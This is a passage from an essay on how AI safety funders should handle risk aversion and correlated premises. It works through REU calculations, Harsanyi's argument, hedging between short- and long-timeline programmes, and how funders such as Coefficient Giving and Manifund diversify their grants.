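Fisher's criticism applies fully to donors who all want to prevent the same catastrophe. If 1,000 donors split the cost of a portfolio equally, each pays a thousandth of the cost but faces the whole outcome, because the catastrophe either happens to all of them or doesn't happen. Similarly, an altruist who cares about how many lives a project saves cares about all of those lives, not only a share that matches their donation. Pooling money therefore spreads the financial risk, and perhaps the embarrassment of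 failure, but not the risk that a risk-averse altruist cares about.

The correlation criticism applies too. For a community of donors, the closest thing to national income is the total good that all its projects do. If most of the community's grants already depend on a premise, another grant that depends on it will succeed or fail with them. Its risk adds to theirs, however many donors there are.

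Sharing a risk may not help even donors who care only about their own part of the outcome. Arrow and Lind's result relies on a smooth utility function, which makes people nearly risk-neutral about tiny stakes. REU can remain risk-averse however small the stakes. With r(p) = p², Samuelson's bet has an REU of −$25. If 100 people each take a hundredth of it, each share has an REU of −$0.25, so the total is still −$25. Tiny shares become acceptable only if the people also face other risks that are independent of the bet, which leads back to the argument from background risk.

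### Arguments that need no long run

Some arguments for maximizing expected value don't depend on repetition, background or sharing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes maximizing expected utility as the orthodox response to uncertainty. But Tarsney points out that a person can satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility theory by maximizing the expectation of any increasing function of lives saved. That person could prefer a 51% chance of saving 10 people to a 50% chance of saving 1,000, so an argument for risk neutrality needs a premise beyond these axioms.

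In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi added the interests of the people affected. Suppose each person's preferences and the moral ranking of options all satisfy the axioms, and the moral ranking respects unanimous preferences. Harsanyi proved that the moral ranking must then maximize the expected weighted sum of everyone's utilities. The weights are equal if everyone counts equally.

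In the disease case, suppose nobody knows which 400 of the 1,000 infected people the safe response would save. Each person then has a 50% chance of survival under the gamble and a 40% chance under the safe response, so all 1,000 prefer the gamble. An official who chooses the safe response because they are averse to risk in the total number saved overrides the preference of every person the choice affects.

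Correlation has no effect on this argument. Although the 1,000 people live or die together, each still has a 50% chance of surviving. Suppose each successful grant in the earlier example would save one person out of 1,000, and nobody knows who. Each person then has a 0.5% chance of being saved by the risky grants and a 0.3% chance of being saved by the safe ones, whether or not the grants share a premise.

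A defender of risk aversion can reject Harsanyi's argument in at least two places. One is the claim that morality must respect unanimous preferences between risky options. The defender may say that individuals' chances of survival leave out something important, which is how likely it is that everyone dies at once. This has some appeal, but the official then has to tell each of the 1,000 people that their own chance of survival is lower so that they are less likely to all die together, even though none of them asked for that.

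The other is the independence axiom. Roughly, if two options have the same result in some circumstances, those circumstances shouldn't affect the choice between them. Despite its name, the axiom isn't about whether gambles are correlated. Buchak's theory violates it. Suppose a premise is 50% likely to be true. If it is false, grants A and B both lead to a world worth 10. If it is true, A leads to a world worth 3, while B has an even chance of leading to one worth 8 or 0. A funder with r(p) = p² who knew the premise was true would choose A, which has an REU of 3 against 2 for B. If they knew it was false, they would be indifferent. But when they don't know, they choose B, which has an REU of 5 against 4.75 for A. Buchak holds that people may reasonably care about how an outcome compares with everything else that could have happened. Critics find it strange that the funder would lose their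 reason for choosing B once they learned about the premise, whether or not it was true.

Harsanyi's argument is also limited. It is simplest to apply when the question is who lives and who dies. If people can gain different amounts of welfare, their utilities may reflect their own aversion to risk, so maximizing the expected sum of utilities isn't the same as being risk-neutral about total welfare. If the choice affects who will ever exist, as preventing extinction does, Mogensen's difficulty applies again, because someone who might never exist may have no overall prospect to compare. The argument therefore supports risk neutrality more strongly about people alive today, whom an AI catastrophe could kill, than about future generations.

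Another kind of argument uses separability, the idea that a choice shouldn't depend on things it doesn't affect. If a distant civilisation will have the same fate whatever a funder does, it seems the funder can leave it out of the decision. An expected-utility maximizer who ignores every fixed amount of unaffected value must already have a linear or exponential utility function, like the agents whose choices never change when a gamble is repeated.

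*Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz, 2018) proves that expected value is the only measure of a gamble's worth that meets three conditions, for gambles whose extreme outcomes are rare enough that their mean, variance and higher moments are all finite. The first condition is that a certain gain of 1 is worth 1. The second is that a dominant gamble is worth at least as much as the one it dominates. The third, known as additivity, is that two independent gambles together are worth the sum of their separate values.

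The proof uses a theorem much like Tarsney's result. If X has a higher expected value than Y, there is some independent background risk Z for which X plus Z dominates Y plus Z. By the second condition, X plus Z is then worth at least as much as Y plus Z. By additivity, we can subtract the worth of Z from both sides, so X alone is worth at least as much as Y alone. The proof does not require anyone to actually face Z.

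For the same reason, this argument doesn't require a funder's grants to be independent. It shows how to value any gamble, including a portfolio of grants that all depend on one premise. The portfolio's expected value is then the sum of the grants' expected values, however correlated the grants are.

A risk-averse funder must reject additivity, unless they have an exponential utility function. Exponential functions satisfy all three conditions for bounded gambles, but assign a value of minus infinity to some of the unbounded gambles that the theorem covers. The many-gambles argument works on agents with r(p) = p² only because they violate additivity, valuing a hundred of Samuelson's tosses at far more than a hundred times the value of one. The funder can reply that assuming additivity begs the question, since risks that partly cancel out may reasonably be worth more together than apart.

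If independent risks affect each other's worth, as that reply implies, the distant civilisation's fate can affect the funder's choice between grants. Tarsney's argument then gives the funder reason to move towards maximising expected value on every premise that has no bearing on the background. The funder can avoid this by applying risk aversion only to the difference they make, which removes the background from the comparison. But they then face the objections to difference-making risk aversion, including that it can favour an option that is worse for the world.

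## Can a funder reduce the dependence by spreading grants across premises?

A funder who is still risk-averse after these arguments can reduce the portfolio's risk by including grants that succeed if the shared premise is false, though this usually lowers the portfolio's expected value. Adding more grants that depend on the same premise won't help.

### Two programmes with opposite premises

Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to arrive soon or late. One programme does 12 units of good if AI arrives soon and none if it arrives late. Another does 10 units if AI arrives late and none if it arrives soon. Each figure assumes the programme gets the whole budget. A programme with half the money does half as much good.

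If the funder puts everything on the short-timelines programme, the expected value is 6. With r(p) = p², the REU is 12 × ¼ = 3. Dividing the money among a hundred projects that all need short timelines changes neither figure, since together they still yield 12 or 0.

Suppose a share x of the budget goes to the short-timelines programme and the rest to the other. The portfolio yields 12x if AI arrives soon and 10(1 − x) if it arrives late. The two yields are equal when x is 5/11, or about 45%.

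| Portfolio | AI arrives soon | AI arrives late | Expected value | REU with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on short timelines | 12 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| All on long timelines | 0 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 45% short, 55% long | 5.45 | 5.45 | 5.45 | 5.45 |

The hedge lowers expected value by about 0.55 and eliminates the risk. It is the best split for this funder at any probability of short timelines between about 26% and 67%, so staff whose forecasts differ within that range could still agree on it. A risk-neutral funder moves the whole budget from one programme to the other when that probability crosses 45%. A funder only slightly averse to risk, with r(p) = p¹·¹, doesn't hedge when the odds are even.

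Unrelated premises help less. If the second programme instead needed an unrelated premise with a probability of one half, the same split would have a 25% chance of achieving nothing, and its REU would be 3.41. A funder would need many unrelated premises to do much better. Suppose the budget is divided equally among ten programmes, each with its own unrelated premise of probability one half, and each worth 12 if its premise is true and it receives the whole budget. This split has an REU of 4.94 and keeps the full expected value of 6. But AI safety may not offer ten equally good programmes whose premises are unrelated.

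The example counts only the good the funder adds. If the units are instead percentage points of risk removed from a single catastrophe, hedging leaves the overall risk 0.55 points higher, which is a bad trade for anyone who cares whether the catastrophe happens.

Hedging can also be a mistake for a funder who is risk-averse about total value, including value their grants don't affect. Suppose the world will be worth 100 units more if AI arrives late, whatever the funder does. For this funder, putting everything on short timelines has an REU of 34, compared with 30.5 for the split, because the grants then help in the worse future. If the premise had no bearing on how well the future goes, background risk would make the same funder nearly risk-neutral, and they would again have little reason to hedge. An even hedge therefore mostly suits people who are risk-averse about the difference they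 make.

### Why a risk-neutral funder may split too

So far, each dollar has done as much good as the last. Suppose instead that results grow with the square root of a programme's share, so that a quarter of the budget achieves half as much as all of it. A risk-neutral funder should then put 59% on short timelines and 41% on long ones, which raises the expected value from 6 to about 7.8. The funder with r(p) = p² should put 41% on short timelines and 59% on long ones, and gets about 7.7 whether timelines turn out to be short or long. Hedging now lowers that funder's expected value by only 0.13.

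Coefficient Giving has given this reason for dividing its money between causes. In *Worldview Diversification (2016)*, Karnofsky wrote that the organisation aimed to be risk-neutral, because a funder that does no good faces nothing like bankruptcy. But he also guessed that, beyond a certain point, ten times the money would accomplish only about twice as much in areas such as AI risk.

Suppose there are ten areas, and a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good in the best one and 1 unit in each of the others. If spending ten times as much in an area only doubles the good done, putting the whole budget in the best area yields 10 units, while spreading it evenly yields 14. Under that assumption, concentrating the money does more good only if the best area is more than nine times as good as each of the others. Karnofsky therefore limited the argument to areas of roughly similar expected value.

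A risk-neutral funder may also want grants with opposite premises because success is worth more when other efforts have failed. A staff member at Founders Pledge, which advises donors, wrote in a comment on *Uncorrelated Bets*, a 2022 Effective Altruism Forum post, that the organization looks for climate grants whose results are negatively correlated, because damage from warming rises faster than the warming itself. Removing carbon from the air, for example, matters most if attempts to cut emissions fail. Similarly, if each of several safety techniques could prevent a catastrophe alone, each matters most when the others fail.

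A funder's decision to diversify is therefore poor evidence of its attitude to risk. A large funder would often spread its grants even if it were indifferent to risk, because of diminishing returns. A small donor has much less reason to diversify, since its gift is too small for returns to diminish much.

### Which timelines offer more leverage?

In the example, the short-timelines programme does more good if timelines are short than the long-timelines programme does if they are long. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether this holds for real grants. They call the good a strategy can do in a given scenario its leverage, which is separate from the scenario's probability.

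Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that the AI safety community probably underrates work that takes five years or more. Such projects can grow for a long time. For example, more than 10,000 people have joined Giving What We Can, which Ord and William MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage donations to effective charities. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, accounting for the chance that AI arrives first leaves it the best option about half the time.

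A commenter on the post replies that most people should still concentrate on short timelines, because fewer people are preparing for them, the danger is greater, and it is easier to plan for a world much like today's. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord agreed that work on short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, but still recommended a balanced portfolio.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Longer timelines give the people working on AI risk more time to learn and gather resources. The effective altruism movement, for instance, has grown by about 10% to 25% a year. At those rates it would be roughly two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. But governments and other donors would also have more time to prepare, so they may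 take the best opportunities first.

Forethought adds that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. In the same paper, Mia Taylor and MacAskill each estimated humanity's chances of avoiding four other failures after averting a takeover, including extreme concentration of power, and war or engineered pandemics. Taylor's estimates multiply to 0.21 for the 2027 scenario and 0.27 for the 2035 scenario, and MacAskill's to 0.044 and 0.068. Taylor's results are about four to five times MacAskill's, but both think averting a takeover is worth more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, by about 30% and 50% respectively. Both give lower values for 2045 than for 2035, mainly because they expect China to have more influence by then.

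These are guesses, and Taylor and MacAskill say that on another day they could easily have favoured short timelines. Their practical advice depends more on what different people can do. Experienced researchers can start now, so they should probably focus on short timelines. Funders should focus on timelines closer to 2035, because few projects could make good use of tens of billions of dollars before the end of 2027, and later there may be AI workers to hire. People who want to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, should consider dates as late as 2045.

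That advice dates from January, and forecasts have since moved much earlier. If a funder now puts 60% on the 2027 scenario and 40% on the 2035 scenario, the later one needs 1.5 times the leverage to be an equally good use of the first dollar. MacAskill's estimate of the future's value implies just enough leverage for that, but Taylor's implies too little. The funder also has to judge how much risk the money can remove in each scenario. This still favours later dates, because large sums are hard to spend quickly.

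Higher leverage can raise or lower a programme's share of a risk-averse funder's budget, depending on how risk aversion is modelled. Suppose the short-timelines programme in the earlier example yields 24 instead of 12. The funder with r(p) = p² cuts its share from 45% to 29%, because less money now achieves as much good there as the rest of the budget does in the other scenario. This funder switches everything to the programme only when it yields more than 30. A funder with square-root utility instead raises the programme's share from 55% to 71%.

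How well the work transfers to the other scenario may matter more. The commenter on Ord's post expects work aimed at short timelines to remain fairly useful if AI arrives late, and work aimed at long timelines to transfer less well. If the short-timelines programme, at its original yield of 12, still does 6 units of good when AI arrives late, a funder with r(p) = p² gains nothing by hedging. Forethought agrees that short-timelines work builds a research community that could later turn to other problems. But it also lists projects that would lose value if postponed, such as building an AI safety community in China, which would take many years. A funder should hedge with such projects before paying for long-timelines work that could start later without loss.

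### Learning from correlated results

Dependence has one advantage: the funder can learn about later grants from early results. In the running example, each of 1,000 risky grants has a 1% chance of success if a premise is true and none if it is false. If the first 300 all fail, the probability of the premise falls from 50% to 0.99³⁰⁰ / (1 + 0.99³⁰⁰), or about 4.7%. Each remaining risky grant then has a chance of success below 0.05%, so the funder should move the rest of the money to the safe grants, which each do 0.3% as much good as a success. If every grant had its own unrelated premise, the funder would learn nothing about the other 700 from 300 failures.

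Suppose the funder plans from the start to make 300 risky grants, then switch to safe ones if all 300 fail and keep making risky ones otherwise.

| Plan | Expected value | REU with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 safe grants | 3 | 3 |
| 1,000 risky grants at once | 5 | 2.06 |
| 300 risky grants, then decide | 5.93 | 3.5 |

The trial beats both alternatives, so a risk-averse funder who would refuse to commit to all the risky grants should still begin with some of them. If the premise is true, the funder has only a 4.9% chance of giving up by mistake.

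Stefánsson points out that the more independent gambles are, the less a planner can learn from one about the others. In one example, a social experiment has an even chance of lowering each generation's wellbeing by 100 units or raising it by 200. For a single generation, a planner with r(p) = p² values the experiment at −25 and rejects it. If society can instead stop after one generation when the experiment fails and continue for ten when it succeeds, the possible results are −100 and 2,000, with an REU of 425.

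That calculation works because one generation's result reveals what will happen to the next. The many-gambles argument requires that no result reveal anything about another. So a funder can justify risky grants by their independence or by what it can learn from them, but the more one justification applies, the less the other does. Learning also helps only if somebody acts on it, and Stefánsson cites Barrett and Buchanan's warning that the knowledge from a social experiment may never be put to good use.

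For AI safety, the larger problem is that advanced AI might arrive after the first 300 results but before the funder can make the other 700 grants. A risk-neutral funder should wait for the results only if the chance of this is below about 21%. Above that, committing all the money at once has the higher expected value, even though there is a 50% chance that every grant will fail.

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives a further reason not to wait. Organisations need time to hire and expand, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for the research group Redwood Research, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Large commitments help organisations plan, but they leave less money to redirect if a premise starts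 to look false.

Feedback can also be slow and indirect. Manifund, which gives individuals money to distribute as grants, began funding AI safety this way in 2023 and is only now judging how its early grants turned out. Its favourite is a $143,000 grant to Timaeus, a research organisation that has since merged into Resolution, to which Coefficient Giving granted $160 million. Manifund values the early grant at $7.6 million by treating it like a stake in a start-up. The later funding is good evidence that the people who chose Timaeus can spot teams that larger funders will want to back, but much weaker evidence that the research will make AI safer, since a larger funder may share their premises.

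A funder can avoid some of the delay by testing the premise directly. In the running example, a funder who knew the answer in advance would make risky grants if the premise were true and safe ones if it were false, for an expected value of 6.5 instead of 5. Finding out would be worth up to 23% of the budget to a risk-neutral funder, and nearly 30% to one with r(p) = p². Experiments on current models can give early evidence about some premises, such as whether a training method works outside the situations it was designed for. Timelines are harder to test, and Ord doubts that the uncertainty about them will go away until transformative AI is almost here, when it will be too late for anything but crude responses.

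### What funders do

Coefficient Giving divides its money between "worldviews", or broad sets of beliefs about what matters and how to achieve it. Its page *Worldview Diversification* describes four, concerned with global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and animals. The page mentions diminishing returns, but its main stated reason for dividing the money is that people with different values may have no common scale for comparing them.

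This approach keeps the funder from spending everything on catastrophic risks, in case that turns out to be a mistake. It doesn't determine how to divide AI safety money between work that assumes short timelines and work that assumes long ones, or between work that assumes alignment is moderately hard and work that assumes it is hopeless, because all of that work can fall within one worldview.

Even grants to other causes may depend on AI timelines. The forum post *Non-AI grantmakers should be pricing in AGI timelines more* compares non-AI grantmakers to the global health and climate donors who failed to prepare for Donald Trump's victory in 2024, although it was about as likely as not. Those donors were unprepared when the US government then cut foreign aid and most of its climate spending. Advanced AI could disrupt other causes in the same way. A twenty-year plan to reform a country's schools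 is therefore a bet on long timelines, while a malaria net that saves a child this year will have helped before any such disruption.

Within AI safety, Coefficient Giving has a team that looks for projects that would be especially helpful if transformative AI arrives soon, according to its staff profile *Claire Zabel*. Coefficient Giving says its other AI teams specialise by theme and hedge across timelines. It doesn't mention a matching team for long timelines, though it thinks most of its work would be worth doing even if transformative AI takes longer to arrive. Its spending on technical safety, security and building the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. At that scale, its choice of premises largely determines how well hedged the field is.

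People disagree about how well hedged the field is now. Ord thinks that governments and academics do too little to prepare for early AI, but that people who already work on AI risk hedge strongly against early AI and may even be betting on it. A commenter on Ord's post says that the field spends too much on solving alignment and too little on gaining time, and that people researching AI's other problems usually assume long timelines without saying so.

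The balance of grants across the whole field matters more than the balance within any one funder's portfolio. Suppose other donors control 90% of the money and spend 80% of it on work that assumes short timelines. In the two-programme example, a funder who controls the remaining 10% and wants to hedge the field should spend all of it on work that assumes long timelines. Even then, 72% of the total would go to short-timeline work. Splitting the 10% evenly would make the funder's own portfolio look diversified but would do less to balance the field.

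Regranting, in which a donor lets many individuals choose grants, is the most common proposal for widening the range of projects. In 2025 Manifund's 13 regrantors gave away $2 million. Manifund recommends regranting because it is quick, is easy to expand and draws on personal networks. It also argues from diminishing returns that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000. These reasons would apply even if all the regrantors agreed about AI.

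Regrantors may well agree with one another. Manifund says that many of its best regrantors have worked at AI companies, and it now wants them to fund part of their own budgets, which would also tie the grants to those companies' fortunes. Another regrantor writes in *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* that they will search applications for terms such as "superintelligence risk". One regrantor with this focus adds variety to a field that neglects the subject, but twenty would be making the same bet.

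Some funders look for missing projects instead of waiting for applications. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, one grantmaking team says that as its timelines have shortened, it has put more effort into finding founders to fill gaps, such as the need for better ways to verify international agreements. This can add a new premise to a portfolio, but if staff identify the gaps by assuming short timelines, the new projects will share that assumption.

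*Uncorrelated Bets* asked the effective altruism movement to look for hidden correlations of this kind. Its main argument, drawn from investing, compares two stocks. Each year, the first has a 95% chance of growing tenfold and a 5% chance of becoming worthless, while the second has an even chance of doubling or staying the same. The first has a much higher expected return, but an investor who keeps everything in it for a hundred years has only a 0.6% chance of having any money left.

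A commenter replied that investors can reinvest their winnings, whereas the benefits of most grants go straight to other people. Since nothing compounds, the commenter argued, the movement should make the grants with the highest expected value. Others answered that talent and reputation do compound, and that a promising charity may close if nobody funds it now. The commenter is right about most grants, but not about those that build up the field. Even in the stock example, an investor who wants the fastest long-run growth should keep about 94% in the riskier stock. The small remainder is enough to avoid ruin, so the example doesn't show that a funder should spread its money widely.

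A funder can check for a shared premise by asking what belief all its AI safety grants have in common. The post looked for one in Founders Pledge's climate fund and found that all the grants tried to limit climate change and none helped people adapt to it. The Future Fund, for example, used regranting partly to avoid correlated bets, according to the Founders Pledge commenter, but every regrantor's budget still came from FTX.

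A newer version of the argument, which appeared in 2026 as AI safety funding grew, is that funders with plenty of money should worry most about overlooking whole kinds of work, and should back people who think in very different ways. One suggestion is to fund citizens' assemblies on AI. These don't depend on any particular alignment technique working, so they would add variety to a portfolio of technical research. But they need time and a government willing to listen, so they share premises with training programmes and campaigns for regulation, even if the people running them think very differently.

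### Premises that are hard to hedge

Some premises have no good opposite bet. If a premise fails because alignment turns out to be easy, the funder has little to insure against, since the world is safer. If neither companies nor governments will act on anything that safety researchers and campaigners produce, almost every AI safety grant fails. Giving to malaria charities as a hedge would make sure the money did some good, but it would not reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe.

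It is also hard for a funder to hedge against errors of judgement that its staff may share, because the same staff choose the hedge. Money from people who reason differently would help more. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) calls for new philanthropists to enter the field, but they would reduce this kind of dependence only if they didn't all take advice from the same few grantmakers.

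A funder that can't bet against a premise may be able to make it more likely to be true. Suppose both programmes in the earlier example also need developers to cooperate, which has a 60% chance of happening. The 45/55 split still removes the risk about timing, but it now has a 40% chance of yielding nothing, and its REU is 5.45 × 0.6², or 1.96. If the funder could raise the chance of cooperation to 70%, perhaps by supporting better laws or paying for staff to help companies adopt new methods, the REU would rise to 2.67. This would be worth up to 14% of the budget to a risk-neutral funder, and up to 27% to one with r(p) = p².
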